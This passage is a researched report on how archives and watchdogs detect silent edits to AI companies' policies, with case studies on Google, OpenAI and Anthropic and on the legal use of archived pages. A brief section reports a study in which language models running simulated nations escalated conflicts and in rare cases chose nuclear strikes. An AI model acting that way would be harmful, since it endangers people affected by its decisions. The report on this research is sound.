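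Harvard's law library runs Perma.cc, which courts and law journals use to preserve pages they cite. According to National Law Journal's *5th Circuit Raises Bar for Website Snapshots* (2022), a 2014 study found that nearly half of the web addresses in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the page cited, and that more than 70% of those in three major legal journals no longer worked.

Archives store copies of pages, but readers mostly have to find the changes themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, launched TOSBack to track changes to terms of service in June 2009, four months after the dispute over Facebook's licence. It checked dozens of sites' policies and displayed the differences.

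Open Terms Archive, which began in the French foreign ministry in 2020, does the same job on a larger scale. Volunteers record each document's web address and which part of the page to keep. The software fetches the page, stores the original and a cleaned-up text, and logs each change publicly.

*Generative AI Contrib* is Open Terms Archive's collection on AI services. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, started it in September 2023 to study how AI companies adapted to draft regulation, and volunteers later took over. It covered 141 documents from 48 services, each checked twice a day. Tracking ended on 1 December 2025, before the policy changes of 2026. Because the collection followed terms of service and similar documents, it is more useful for usage policies than for values pages or safety frameworks.

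The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of academics and volunteers, formed after the 2016 US election to monitor federal environmental websites, and it used the same methods. Software flagged changes on tens of thousands of pages, and trained analysts decided which ones mattered. EDGI researchers later estimated that use of the term "climate change" on the pages they studied fell by 38% between 2016 and 2020. The Internet Archive used EDGI's comparison software for the "Changes" feature.

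General page-change alerts are easier to set up. Services such as Visualping and the open-source program changedetection.io email users when a chosen page changes. Commercial monitors of AI companies mostly serve business customers. ConductAtlas' *AI & SaaS intelligence* warns buyers about unannounced changes to prices and usage limits, and one of its alerts from October 2026 concerned payment data in the privacy policy of Cursor, a coding tool. Companies that build on someone else's model have a reason to pay for that information, but few customers have a similar reason to pay for news of a deleted safety pledge, so nonprofits do much of that work.

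### The Midas Project's Watchtower

Watchtower is a public dashboard on which The Midas Project posts changes to AI companies' safety policies and what it considers violations of them. According to The Midas Project's *Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable*, the group started in early 2024, is a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by donations, and relies mostly on volunteers for its campaigns. By early 2025, its executive director, Tyler Johnston, was running an automated system that checked AI companies' safety policies, acceptable-use policies and model documentation for unannounced changes, and was posting some of the results on Twitter.

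The Midas Project also campaigns. It introduced itself as using "public advocacy" to push AI companies towards stronger self-governance, and its first target was Cognition, a start-up that makes coding agents. It later published the OpenAI Files, a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's leadership and governance. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Johnston discussed a subpoena that OpenAI had served on the group and the use of animal-rights watchdogs' tactics against AI companies.

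Johnston and his colleagues therefore have a side in these disputes. This doesn't make their diffs unreliable, since anyone can check the old and new wording against an independent archive, but their interpretation of a change calls for more caution.

Watchtower's best-known find is Anthropic's removal of the White House commitments. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* credits the group with the discovery. Johnston had earlier pointed to six cases in which he said OpenAI had changed its web pages without announcing or acknowledging it.

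More recent findings cover much more than edits. In her article for the group, Gallagher sorts them by whether a company evaded its rules, ignored them or changed them. Only changing the rules necessarily involves a new text, and her example is Anthropic's version 3.0, which the company announced. The disputes over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI's coding model concerned rules that stayed the same. By Gallagher's account, xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49% on the same honesty test, just within the 50% limit.

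Her case against Google depended on asking the company questions. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so The Midas Project asked whether the company had published any.

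A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier model's evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing the model and its testing. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, so the public had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible, but she has no direct evidence of which model Deep Think was using.

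### Why captures can mislead

Some apparent deletions are archiving failures. Many pages arrive almost empty, and a script then loads the text from a separate file. If the archive saved the page but not that file, the capture will be blank where the pledge was. If other text that should be on the page is also missing, the capture probably failed. Even when the archive saved both files, it may have copied them on different days, so the text can be older or newer than the date on the capture.

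Collapsed sections, which open when a reader clicks on a heading, need a different check. Sometimes the hidden text is already in the page's code, so a diff of the code will show an edit but a screenshot won't. In other cases the browser fetches the text only after the click, so an ordinary crawler never records it.

A moved page can look like a deleted one. When a company reorganises its website, the old address may lead to an error message or the home page even though the pledge is unchanged elsewhere on the site. Before reporting a deletion, a monitor should check for redirects and search the whole site for a distinctive sentence from the pledge. If the text has moved from a prominent page to an obscure one, that may be worth reporting as a move.

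Regional versions cause false alarms because a company may show visitors different text depending on where they are. OpenAI has had separate terms for Europe, for example. Open Terms Archive's AI collection lists the European Union and China as its jurisdictions, but its server was in London, which is in neither. A site that chooses its text by the visitor's location could have sent that server a British version. Two captures are comparable only if the crawler fetched them from the same country and in the same language.

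Archived copies can disappear too. A site's owner can ask the Internet Archive to exclude the site from the Wayback Machine, and if the archive agrees, the public loses access to past and future captures. This is the main reason to save evidence in a second archive straight away.

Websites can also block the software that copies their pages. Around the start of 2025, Johnston's checker, which ran changedetection.io on a cloud server, regularly got error messages and checks for human visitors from OpenAI's website, but not from Google's, Meta's or Anthropic's. This made OpenAI's pages harder to monitor, though Johnston did not think OpenAI had done it to stop people from tracking its changes. A checker on a home computer might have got through.

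More websites have restricted archiving since then. Reddit said in August 2025 that it would let the Internet Archive save only Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive's copies. Several large news publishers then added their own restrictions. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, counted 241 news sites that disallowed at least one of the archive's crawlers.

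The archive also had technical problems. Nieman Lab found that it captured the home pages of 100 major news sites 87% less often between mid-May and October 2025 than in the first months of the year. The archive attributed the drop to a breakdown in some of its projects.

These blocks and gaps mainly affect forums and news sites, so they do not stop anyone from archiving a developer's policy page. But the AI industry's demand for training data has helped make it harder to preserve the news reports in which companies explain their edits, which outsiders use to check the industry's promises.

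### When US courts accept an archived page

A reporter can publish a Wayback Machine link and let readers judge it, but a party offering an archived page as an exhibit in a United States court must authenticate it by producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. A judge can skip this step by taking judicial notice of a fact, but only if the fact is common knowledge in the court's area or comes from a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned."

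In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring, Inc*, Judge Higginbotham (2022) of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered whether the Wayback Machine is such a source. In an online auction, Warren Davie had bid $177,500 for a large housing module on behalf of his company, Davie Shoring, which then refused to pay because the module was hard to remove from storage. The company argued that under the auction's terms it owed only 20% of the bid, or $35,500. By the time of the trial, the auction was no longer on the auctioneer's website.

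Davie Shoring offered a printout of the terms, which the auctioneer's office manager had found on the site of Proxibid, the separate company that handled online bidding. Davie Shoring also offered a Wayback Machine capture of Proxibid's page. The trial judge accepted both and limited the damages to $35,500.

The appeals court reversed the judgment. The office manager could only confirm that the printout was what she had found online, because she did not know how Proxibid kept its records and had needed a colleague's help to find the terms. The court also held that a private internet archive "falls short" of the standard for judicial notice, and nobody had given evidence to authenticate the capture. Davie Shoring had therefore not properly proved the web page on which a $142,000 difference depended.

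The decision does not bar archived pages. Higginbotham noted that three other federal appeals courts had let trial judges rely on them when a witness with personal knowledge vouched for the archive. The Internet Archive provides affidavits for this purpose. Since 2017, federal rules have also allowed a written certificate to replace live testimony for records produced by a reliable electronic process.

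Trial courts elsewhere had disagreed about judicial notice. Some had granted it, relying on a brief Federal Circuit order that had denied a request for it. A district court in Texas refused, noting that the Wayback Machine's terms of use disclaim any guarantee of accuracy. After *Weinhoffer*, a litigant in the Fifth Circuit needs an affidavit or a witness, and getting one is a sensible precaution elsewhere. The Fifth Circuit also runs a small archive, where it tries to save the web pages its opinions cite.

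Someone who saved a safety pledge before it was deleted could testify that the copy matches what they saw on the page, and the operator of a monitoring system could explain how the system stores files. Once a lawsuit has begun, the developer's opponent can also ask the developer to admit that it published the text, or demand its internal records of the edit, which would also show when the edit was made.

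The hearsay rule may not be much of an obstacle to using an old pledge as evidence. The rule restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. A party offering an old pledge would usually want to prove only that the developer made it, and the rule does not normally exclude a company's own statements when its opponent offers them.

### What a diff leaves open

Even an authenticated diff shows only that the words changed. A company might delete a promise because it no longer means to keep it, because a lawyer thought the wording too broad, or because a web designer rebuilt the page without knowing why the sentence was there. The diff could look the same in each case. Evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as internal emails, people who worked on the page, or the company's answer to a direct question.

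The timing of a removal can suggest a motive but not prove one. If a pledge disappears the day before a product launch that would have broken it, a link is plausible. The evidence is much weaker if the removal can only be dated to a 23-day window that includes a launch, particularly at a company that launches something every few weeks.

A company's conduct has to be measured separately from its web pages, and outsiders can measure some of it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe AI Watchman, a system they built to test repeatedly whether AI models will discuss more than 400 social issues. They tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on DeepSeek in English and Chinese, and on OpenAI's tool for flagging harmful content. They report that it can detect unannounced changes in company policy. Such changes may appear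 in a model's behaviour without any edit to a web page. The method works because anyone with access to a model can see when it refuses, but outsiders have no similar check on pre-release testing or the security of model weights.

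## Values pages, usage rules and principles reworded at Google and OpenAI, 2018 to February 2025

Between 2018 and early 2025, Google and OpenAI reworded or withdrew six public statements of principle. The statements range from a company motto to a rule that binds customers, and only some are strictly safety pledges. In most cases, nobody has shown that the company's conduct changed as well. The clearest exception is OpenAI's work for the military.

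### Google's motto in its code of conduct, 2018

Google's unofficial motto, "Don't be evil", had been in its employee code of conduct since 2000. In spring 2018 the company removed the motto from the code's preface but kept much of the surrounding language, as Quartz showed by comparing the two versions. The old version described the code as one of the ways Google put "Don't be evil" into practice, and the new version replaced the motto with "Google's values". The last line of the document still began "And remember… don't be evil" and urged employees to speak up if they saw something wrong.

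Gizmodo's *Google Removes 'Don't Be Evil' Clause From Its Code of Conduct* revealed the edit using Wayback Machine captures. The motto was in the preface on 21 April and gone from it by 4 May, according to The Daily Beast (2018), so the edit was made within those 13 days. The page gave 5 April as the date of its last update, which is hard to reconcile with the 21 April capture. Google does not appear to have explained the edit. Some reactions went well beyond the evidence. Common Dreams (2018) collected social media posts such as "Evil is fine now", although the motto was still elsewhere in the code.

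That April, thousands of employees had cited the motto in a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme in which Google's AI analysed drone footage. Google's later actions suggest that the edit was not connected with that dispute. About a month after the new preface appeared in the archive, the company said it would not renew the Maven contract, and days later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, a more specific promise than the motto it had demoted.

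In 2021 three former employees sued Google, arguing that it had fired them for following the motto "Don't be evil", which was still in its code of conduct.

### OpenAI's core values, 2023

OpenAI's careers page used to list six core values for its staff: audacious, thoughtful, unpretentious, impact-driven, collaborative and growth-oriented. In October 2023 Semafor reported that the company had replaced all six with five new ones, "AGI focus", "Intense and scrappy", "Scale", "Make something people love" and "Team spirit". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under "AGI focus", OpenAI wrote that "anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope".

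The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from 'thoughtful' to 'scrappy'* placed the change between 25 September and 16 October. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Semafor.

Business2Community paired each old value with a new one, so that "Audacious" became "AGI focus". The pairing is a guess, because OpenAI replaced the whole list at once. Some old content carried over, since "Team spirit" is close to the old "collaborative" and the explanation of "Intense and scrappy" still asked staff to be unpretentious. "Thoughtful", under which OpenAI had asked people to consider the consequences of their work, has no obvious successor. The new list still mentioned safety, though, as its first value committed the company to "safe, beneficial AGI".

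An outsider could not check anything in either list. OpenAI had been trying to build AGI for years, so a careers page that put this goal first may only have described the company more accurately. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which contains firmer safety promises, stayed on the website.

### OpenAI's offer to show its governing documents, 2024

In December 2023 WIRED asked OpenAI for its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. OpenAI had said in its tax filings that the public could review all three, according to DailyAI, but it refused the request, WIRED reported in January 2024. The documents would have helped outsiders understand the powers of OpenAI's board, which had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and taken him back within days.

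According to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024), OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix indicated that the policy had changed since 2022 and that the company now followed the industry's usual practice of not distributing internal documents. This reply is franker than most, because Felix did not claim that the old promise still held in some other form. But the only reason he gave for the change was other companies' practice, and OpenAI had presented itself from the start as more open than they were.

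Comparing web pages would have helped little here because OpenAI had made the promise in its tax returns. Those returns also contain its mission statement, which OpenAI changed six times in nine years, according to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). WIRED exposed the withdrawal by asking OpenAI to keep its promise, a simple test that few safety pledges allow.

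The only indication of when the change was made is Felix's "since 2022". It is also not certain that OpenAI's conduct changed. The company refused WIRED's request for the documents, but it is unclear whether anyone had asked for or received them before.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare", 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day OpenAI published a rewritten policy with a rule not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". The examples included promoting suicide, developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaking into computer systems without authorisation. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the same rule from a later version of the policy, and the rule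 does not mention the military.

The old wording is easy to confirm without an archive because *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) includes the ban in an appendix. The paper was posted on 7 January, three days before OpenAI removed the ban, the rule that had most plainly prohibited military use. The researchers put language models in charge of eight simulated nations and let them choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models they tested, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, showed some escalation, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The researchers urged caution about any military use of such systems.

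The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) broke the news on 12 January and called the deletion unannounced, which is only partly right because OpenAI had announced the rewrite of its policies. Its notice, quoted by The Independent, described the new policies as "more readable" and said they included "service-specific guidance". The changelog entry for the rewrite in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly calls them "clearer". Neither mentions the military, so the case counts as an omitted change. According to Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, the deletion mostly escaped notice until The Intercept's article a couple of days later.

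Open Terms Archive recorded OpenAI's rewrite, but a volunteer who was looking for changes missed the deletion of the line on military use. In the memo *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, Bai (2024) reported that the new "universal" prohibitions incorporated the existing restrictions, rephrased and with added examples. The memo covers details such as a ban on profanity in the names of custom chatbots but does not mention the military line. OpenAI had reorganised the whole document, so the deletion was one of a great many marked changes.

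Felix first defended the edit to The Intercept as replacing a list with a broader rule. He wrote that OpenAI wanted "universal principles" that were easy to remember, and that a principle like "Don't harm others" applied in many contexts. He would not say whether it ruled out all military use. In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said the update was meant "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

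### Does the broader rule cover what the old one did?

If OpenAI's new rule were broader, it would prohibit everything the old one did and more. The table shows whether this holds for some possible uses, a few of them from The Intercept's reporting.

| Possible use | Old rule: no "military and warfare" | New rule: no harm to others, no weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a warhead | Prohibited | Prohibited, as weapons development |
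| Choosing targets for an air strike | Prohibited | Probably prohibited, as injuring others |
| Summarising intelligence for a combat unit | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Advising commanders on strategy | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Planning deliveries of fuel and ammunition | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Writing software for a command network | Prohibited | Unclear, unless the network counts as part of a weapon |
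| Breaking into an enemy's computers on a government's orders | Prohibited | Depends on whose authorisation counts |
| Defending military computer networks | Prohibited | Allowed, going by Felix's DARPA example |
| Processing an army's procurement orders | Prohibited | Apparently allowed |

The new rule clearly covers only the first of these nine uses, and probably the second. It is broader in that it applies to any way of hurting people, not just to a list of risky activities, but it is much narrower for a military customer.

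Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology whom The Intercept consulted, thought the switch from "military and warfare" to "weapons" could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons, narrowly defined. She considered that distinction disingenuous because command and control systems are part of how a weapon works. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected to the new policy's greater emphasis on complying with the law, because much warfare and weapons development is lawful.

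Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said at Davos the same month as the edit that the company had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" use. If so, the rewrite did more than clarify the rule. The old policy's wording does allow a narrower reading, which is a reasonable objection to the table's middle column. The policy listed "military and warfare" under activity with a high risk of physical harm. OpenAI could have argued that an army's purchase orders carry no such risk and were never covered, in which case the edit changed less.

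### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI's conduct did change. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that detect and bring down hostile drones. OpenAI said this complied with its policies because the purpose was to defend people. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in areas that included "warfighting". A customer could hardly have done that work under the old ban unless OpenAI had made an exception.

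The edit removed a sentence that critics could have quoted against these later contracts, but it did not cause them. OpenAI could have dropped the ban later or not enforced it. The Intercept had reported in 2023 that the company would not say whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and in January 2024 it found signs that American military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Felix's second email is good evidence that OpenAI had contracts like these in mind.

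OpenAI's weak enforcement was normal for the industry. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared 30 developers' policies as of April 2024. He found that developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce their rules. Only seven of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited weapons uses, and OpenAI's was one of the longer ones, with 46 prohibitions. By that standard, its new wording was not especially lax, and its old ban on all military use had been unusually strict.

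The version of the policy effective from 20 November 2026 again includes rules specifically for these customers. It prohibits national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", and OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to other rules. Approved partners must preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. The changelog entry for this version mentions the approval requirement. The rule for armies is therefore easier to work out than it was in 2024, but it depends on OpenAI's case-by-case decisions.

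### OpenAI's line on politically unbiased models, 2025

A year after the military edit, OpenAI published an "economic blueprint", a set of proposals for American AI policy. The original draft included the statement that AI models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default". OpenAI removed those words from a new draft, available from Monday 13 January 2025. TechCrunch reported the deletion the next day, and The Star's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025) carried a summary.

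The edit was made within a short period, but its exact timing is unclear. The Information described the document as released that Monday morning and quoted the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from it. Its reporter may have worked from an advance copy, in which case few members of the public saw the line. OpenAI may just as well have posted the first draft and replaced it within hours.

OpenAI replied that it had made the edit to "streamline" the document, and that other texts, including its Model Spec, already "make the point on objectivity". The Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The claim mostly held up, since one of the defaults in the Model Spec was to assume an objective point of view. Objectivity is not quite the same as political neutrality, but the two are close enough that readers lost little from the deletion.

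OpenAI may also have removed the line because it preferred not to commit itself in writing on political bias. Donald Trump was a week from taking office, and several of his allies accused ChatGPT of a left-wing bias. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told The Information that the company tried to make its systems neutral but that "there's a subjective nature to that". His comment suggests he knew the line would be hard to live up to, but it is not evidence that he or anyone else had it removed for that reason.

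OpenAI still seems to have this aim. In October 2025 it published a test of political bias in its own models and reported that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of it. OpenAI measured this itself, but other researchers can test the models by asking them political questions.

### Google's AI Principles, 2025

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, days after it confirmed that it would not renew the Maven contract. Along with seven objectives, it named four kinds of AI that it would not "design or deploy". A copy of Google's principles from April 2024 still has all four:

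- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, though Google would go ahead if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or to help do so directly
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

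Google's pledges were narrower than many headlines suggested, and did not rule out all surveillance or all military work. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported at the time that the company would continue with noncombat military projects such as veterans' health care and search and rescue. The report also noted that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had not explained how anyone would hold the company to its principles. Google had warned beneath its list of pledges that the list "may evolve".

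The list was still on the page on 30 January 2025 but was gone by 4 February, according to the Washington Post report *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Bloomberg's reporters had screenshots of the old page, according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025). Several news organisations compared versions on the same day, so there was little doubt about the text.

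Google did announce new principles that day, in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab DeepMind, and the senior executive James Manyika. Under the heading "Updating AI Principles", they wrote that Google was updating them "to focus on three core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not say that Google had removed the list of applications it would not pursue. The post does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance". The closest they came to hinting at the removal was the phrase "national security", which they used twice, once in arguing that democracies should lead in AI and work together on AI that supports it.

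Google also left a change out of its announcement, and the omission is starker than OpenAI's. OpenAI had rewritten a long policy, and its one-sentence notice couldn't have listed every altered line. Google had room to mention that it had withdrawn its only list of things it would refuse to build, but its post leaves this out. The post is well over a thousand words long and gives reasons for revising the principles, including global competition over AI and the spread of common international standards.

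WIRED reported that Google also added a note to Pichai's original 2018 blog post directing readers to the latest version. The post stayed up with all four promises intact, so anyone who followed the note could have compared the two texts on Google's own websites, which isn't possible with most silent edits.

When reporters asked about the missing list, a spokesperson sent them the blog post. In a story carried by Daily Sabah, *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025), Agence France-Presse noted that the post "made no mention of the promises". A year later, Google (2026) said the update reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" and again did not mention what it had removed.

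Parts of the old list remain as considerations. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" under the new principles. These are meant to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and Manyika also kept the test of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" compared with the old ban.

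The criticism is harsh, but the centre has a point about the form of the commitment. Google had said it would not build technology whose purpose violated human rights, and it now says it will use due diligence to stay consistent with them. The difference is larger for weapons, because most weapons are legal under international law. Google could now build an AI guidance system for a missile, which the old text prohibited, if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks and that the project respected the law.

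It is not publicly known whether Google has built anything of the kind. Its defence business grew both before and after the edit. In 2022 Google and three rivals won a shared Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million. Neither contract is clearly for weapons, so the old list might have allowed both. OpenAI's case is clearer because its old rule named the customer's whole line of business, whereas Google's named only certain products.

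### How the companies' replies compare

OpenAI and Google used a handful of explanations for these edits, and each one can be tested in its own way.

A company that calls an edit a clarification is claiming that the meaning stayed the same, so it should be able to confirm that the new text still prohibits everything the old text did. Felix declined to confirm this for military uses, and his later email about national security work came close to conceding that the meaning had changed.

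A company that calls an edit a simplification admits that it removed something but claims that readers don't need it, usually because the company makes the same point elsewhere. OpenAI supported this claim reasonably well on political bias, since it named the other document and the document roughly matched OpenAI's description. Google hinted at a similar defence when Hassabis and Manyika noted that the company still had "specific product policies and clear terms of use" containing prohibitions. But those rules limit what customers may do with Google's products, so they can't replace a promise about what Google itself will build.

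The broader-rule defence is the hardest to judge at a glance because a general principle leaves more to interpretation than a list but sounds stricter. A ban on harming people, for example, seems to cover war, but the company that wants the contract decides what the ban covers. In April 2025, critics complained that OpenAI had also "quietly" reduced the commitments in its safety framework (Fortune, 2025), although other experts praised the revision for its clearer risk categories.

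A company can make any of these defences without saying what it now allows. OpenAI came closest to saying so when it mentioned DARPA in its second email to The Intercept, which it sent only after the article had appeared.

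## Anthropic's removal of the White House commitments, February and March 2025

After The Midas Project found that the July 2023 White House commitments were no longer on Anthropic's website, the company said in March 2025 that nothing of substance had changed and that it would fix the page. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, defended their new text when reporters asked about their rewordings.

### From a tracker to the Transparency Hub

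Anthropic published the page in November 2024. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported that it covered 72 commitments the company had made over the previous sixteen months. That period began in July 2023, so the White House commitments were presumably the oldest on the list. Anthropic's policy chief told Swift that the company wanted to "walk the walk when you talk the talk" and that the page might be a first step towards industry standards.

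The 72 promises came from a few documents. Later copies of the page list eight, including the July 2023 commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul and the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. The others include pledges on elections, child sexual abuse and extremist content.

On 27 February 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a Transparency Hub, which incorporated the tracker and included the company's first figures on banned accounts, appeals and government requests for data. In the announcement, the company complained about the growing number of overlapping documentation requirements and presented the hub as "a unified framework" for meeting them. It promised to keep "raising the bar on transparency" and did not mention removing any commitments.

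### What disappeared, and when

By 5 March, The Midas Project had reported in a series of posts on X that the White House commitments were missing from the hub. It noted that the hub had previously been called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". TechCrunch covered the posts on 5 March, and People of Color in Tech followed on 6 March.

Both outlets gave the same two examples of removed promises, one to share information on managing AI risks and one to research bias and discrimination. Both promises come from the same White House document, and neither outlet described them as the only ones missing. However, the People of Color in Tech headline mentioned only the promise on bias and discrimination, which could suggest that Anthropic had singled it out for deletion.

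The Midas Project noted that a separate White House pledge remained on the page. In September 2024, Anthropic and several other companies had promised the Biden administration that they would work to keep their models from producing sexual images of people without their consent, partly by taking more care over training data.

The date of the edit is less certain. TechCrunch, relying on The Midas Project, reported that the commitments were deleted the previous week, which would be 24 February to 2 March. That range comes from the report rather than from dated captures of the page, so it can't show whether the commitments disappeared before, on or after the day the hub launched. The hub launched on the Thursday of that week, which makes a connection likely.

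The Midas Project also argued that nothing in the commitments made them temporary or dependent on which party held the presidency. The text supports this, since the only end point it gives is regulation covering substantially the same issues. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the companies that joined that September, has the same clause. In February 2025 the United States had no such regulation, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models would not apply until August. Anthropic never argued that the commitments had expired, and it had no good argument for that position.

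### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic did not immediately respond to TechCrunch, which published its article without a comment from the company and later added a spokesperson's statement. The spokesperson wrote that Anthropic remained committed to the voluntary commitments and that the hub's content still reflected its progress on them. The spokesperson also said Anthropic would add a section directly citing where that progress matched the commitments, to prevent further confusion.

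Clark replied to The Midas Project's thread on X. "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion", he wrote, adding that Anthropic was working on a fix and still followed the commitments. People of Color in Tech paraphrased him as saying that the removal was unintentional, but he didn't say so in the words it quoted. His reply would still be accurate if someone at Anthropic had deleted the commitments deliberately, thinking them redundant.

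Neither reply disputed that the text was gone. If the commitments had still been visible on the hub, Anthropic would probably have pointed to them. The promise of a new section and Clark's mention of a fix are the best evidence, apart from The Midas Project's own account, that visitors could no longer find them.

### What the archived copies list

In the older of two archived PDFs from 2025, Anthropic's page ends with a "List of Voluntary Commitments", and the July 2023 commitments are fourth of the eight items. They are in the same place in the newer copy, dated 28 August 2025.

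The older copy is hard to date. Its "last updated" line reads 19 November 2024, but it mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work, which the company launched in February 2025. It is also titled "Transparency Hub" and links to the hub's page on platform security, so it probably dates from the February launch or later. This copy still describes Claude's output as "text-only", whereas the August version mentions speech.

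Anthropic could have saved this copy either just before the commitments disappeared or after it restored them. The later date is more likely, because the company said within days of the launch that it was working on a fix, and a copy for a half-yearly archive could date from any time up to the end of June. Either way, the commitments were back by 28 August, 176 days after TechCrunch's article.

Anthropic added at least the passage on the Economic Index without changing the page's date of last update. If the older copy is from after the fix, the company restored the commitments without marking that edit either.

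The promised section is harder to find. The hub's "Related Commitments" lines are the obvious place to cite the July 2023 commitments, but none of the 19 lines in the older copy does so. Twelve cite the G7 code. The July 2023 commitments are the only entry on the list of eight that no section cites, and the same is true of Anthropic's August copy.

Such a citation is roughly what the spokesperson had promised, and Anthropic could have provided it by adding a few words to existing lines. The PDFs may be missing some of the page's text, though. Anthropic introduced its list as a summary of each commitment's "core aims", but the PDFs preserve only the titles. Any text about how the company's work matched the White House commitments could have been in a part of the list that a visitor had to open. In the PDFs, Anthropic lists the commitments by name again but does not connect them to its work.

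A plain-text copy of the page's 23 July 2026 version does not establish whether the White House commitments were still listed. It has the heading "List of Voluntary Commitments" and the usual introduction, followed by links to the archived versions, with no entries in between. Anthropic is unlikely to have left the list empty on purpose, so the entries probably load separately in a browser. Their absence from the copy is therefore not evidence that Anthropic removed them a second time.

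The labels in that version did load. Anthropic had revised them since August 2025 to add two newer pledges, from the Trusted Tech Alliance and a summit in New Delhi. The labels still did not include the July 2023 commitments, although they did include the White House pledge on sexual images.

### Whether the hub still covered the eight promises

The table compares the White House text with the older 2025 copy, promise by promise, so readers can check the spokesperson's claim that the hub's content reflected progress on the commitments.

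| White House promise | What Anthropic reported on the hub |
|---|---|
| Test models with internal and external red-teaming | Both kinds of red-teaming, among techniques it "may employ" |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | Founding membership of an industry forum, and work with the UK and US AI safety institutes |
| Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | Two-party controls on access to models, and a separate section on cybersecurity and insider threats |
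| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Two private programmes that pay for such reports |
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | No watermarking, because Claude produced only text |
| Report on models' abilities and limitations | A model card or addendum with each new model |
| Research societal risks, including bias and privacy | Research on discriminatory outputs and socioeconomic effects |
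| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Customers' work on cancer drugs and energy use in buildings |

The hub contained some information on every item, including bias and discrimination, the subject of the harshest headline, so the spokesperson's claim is largely accurate. In all three copies, the company also named "representation and discrimination" among the societal effects it studies.

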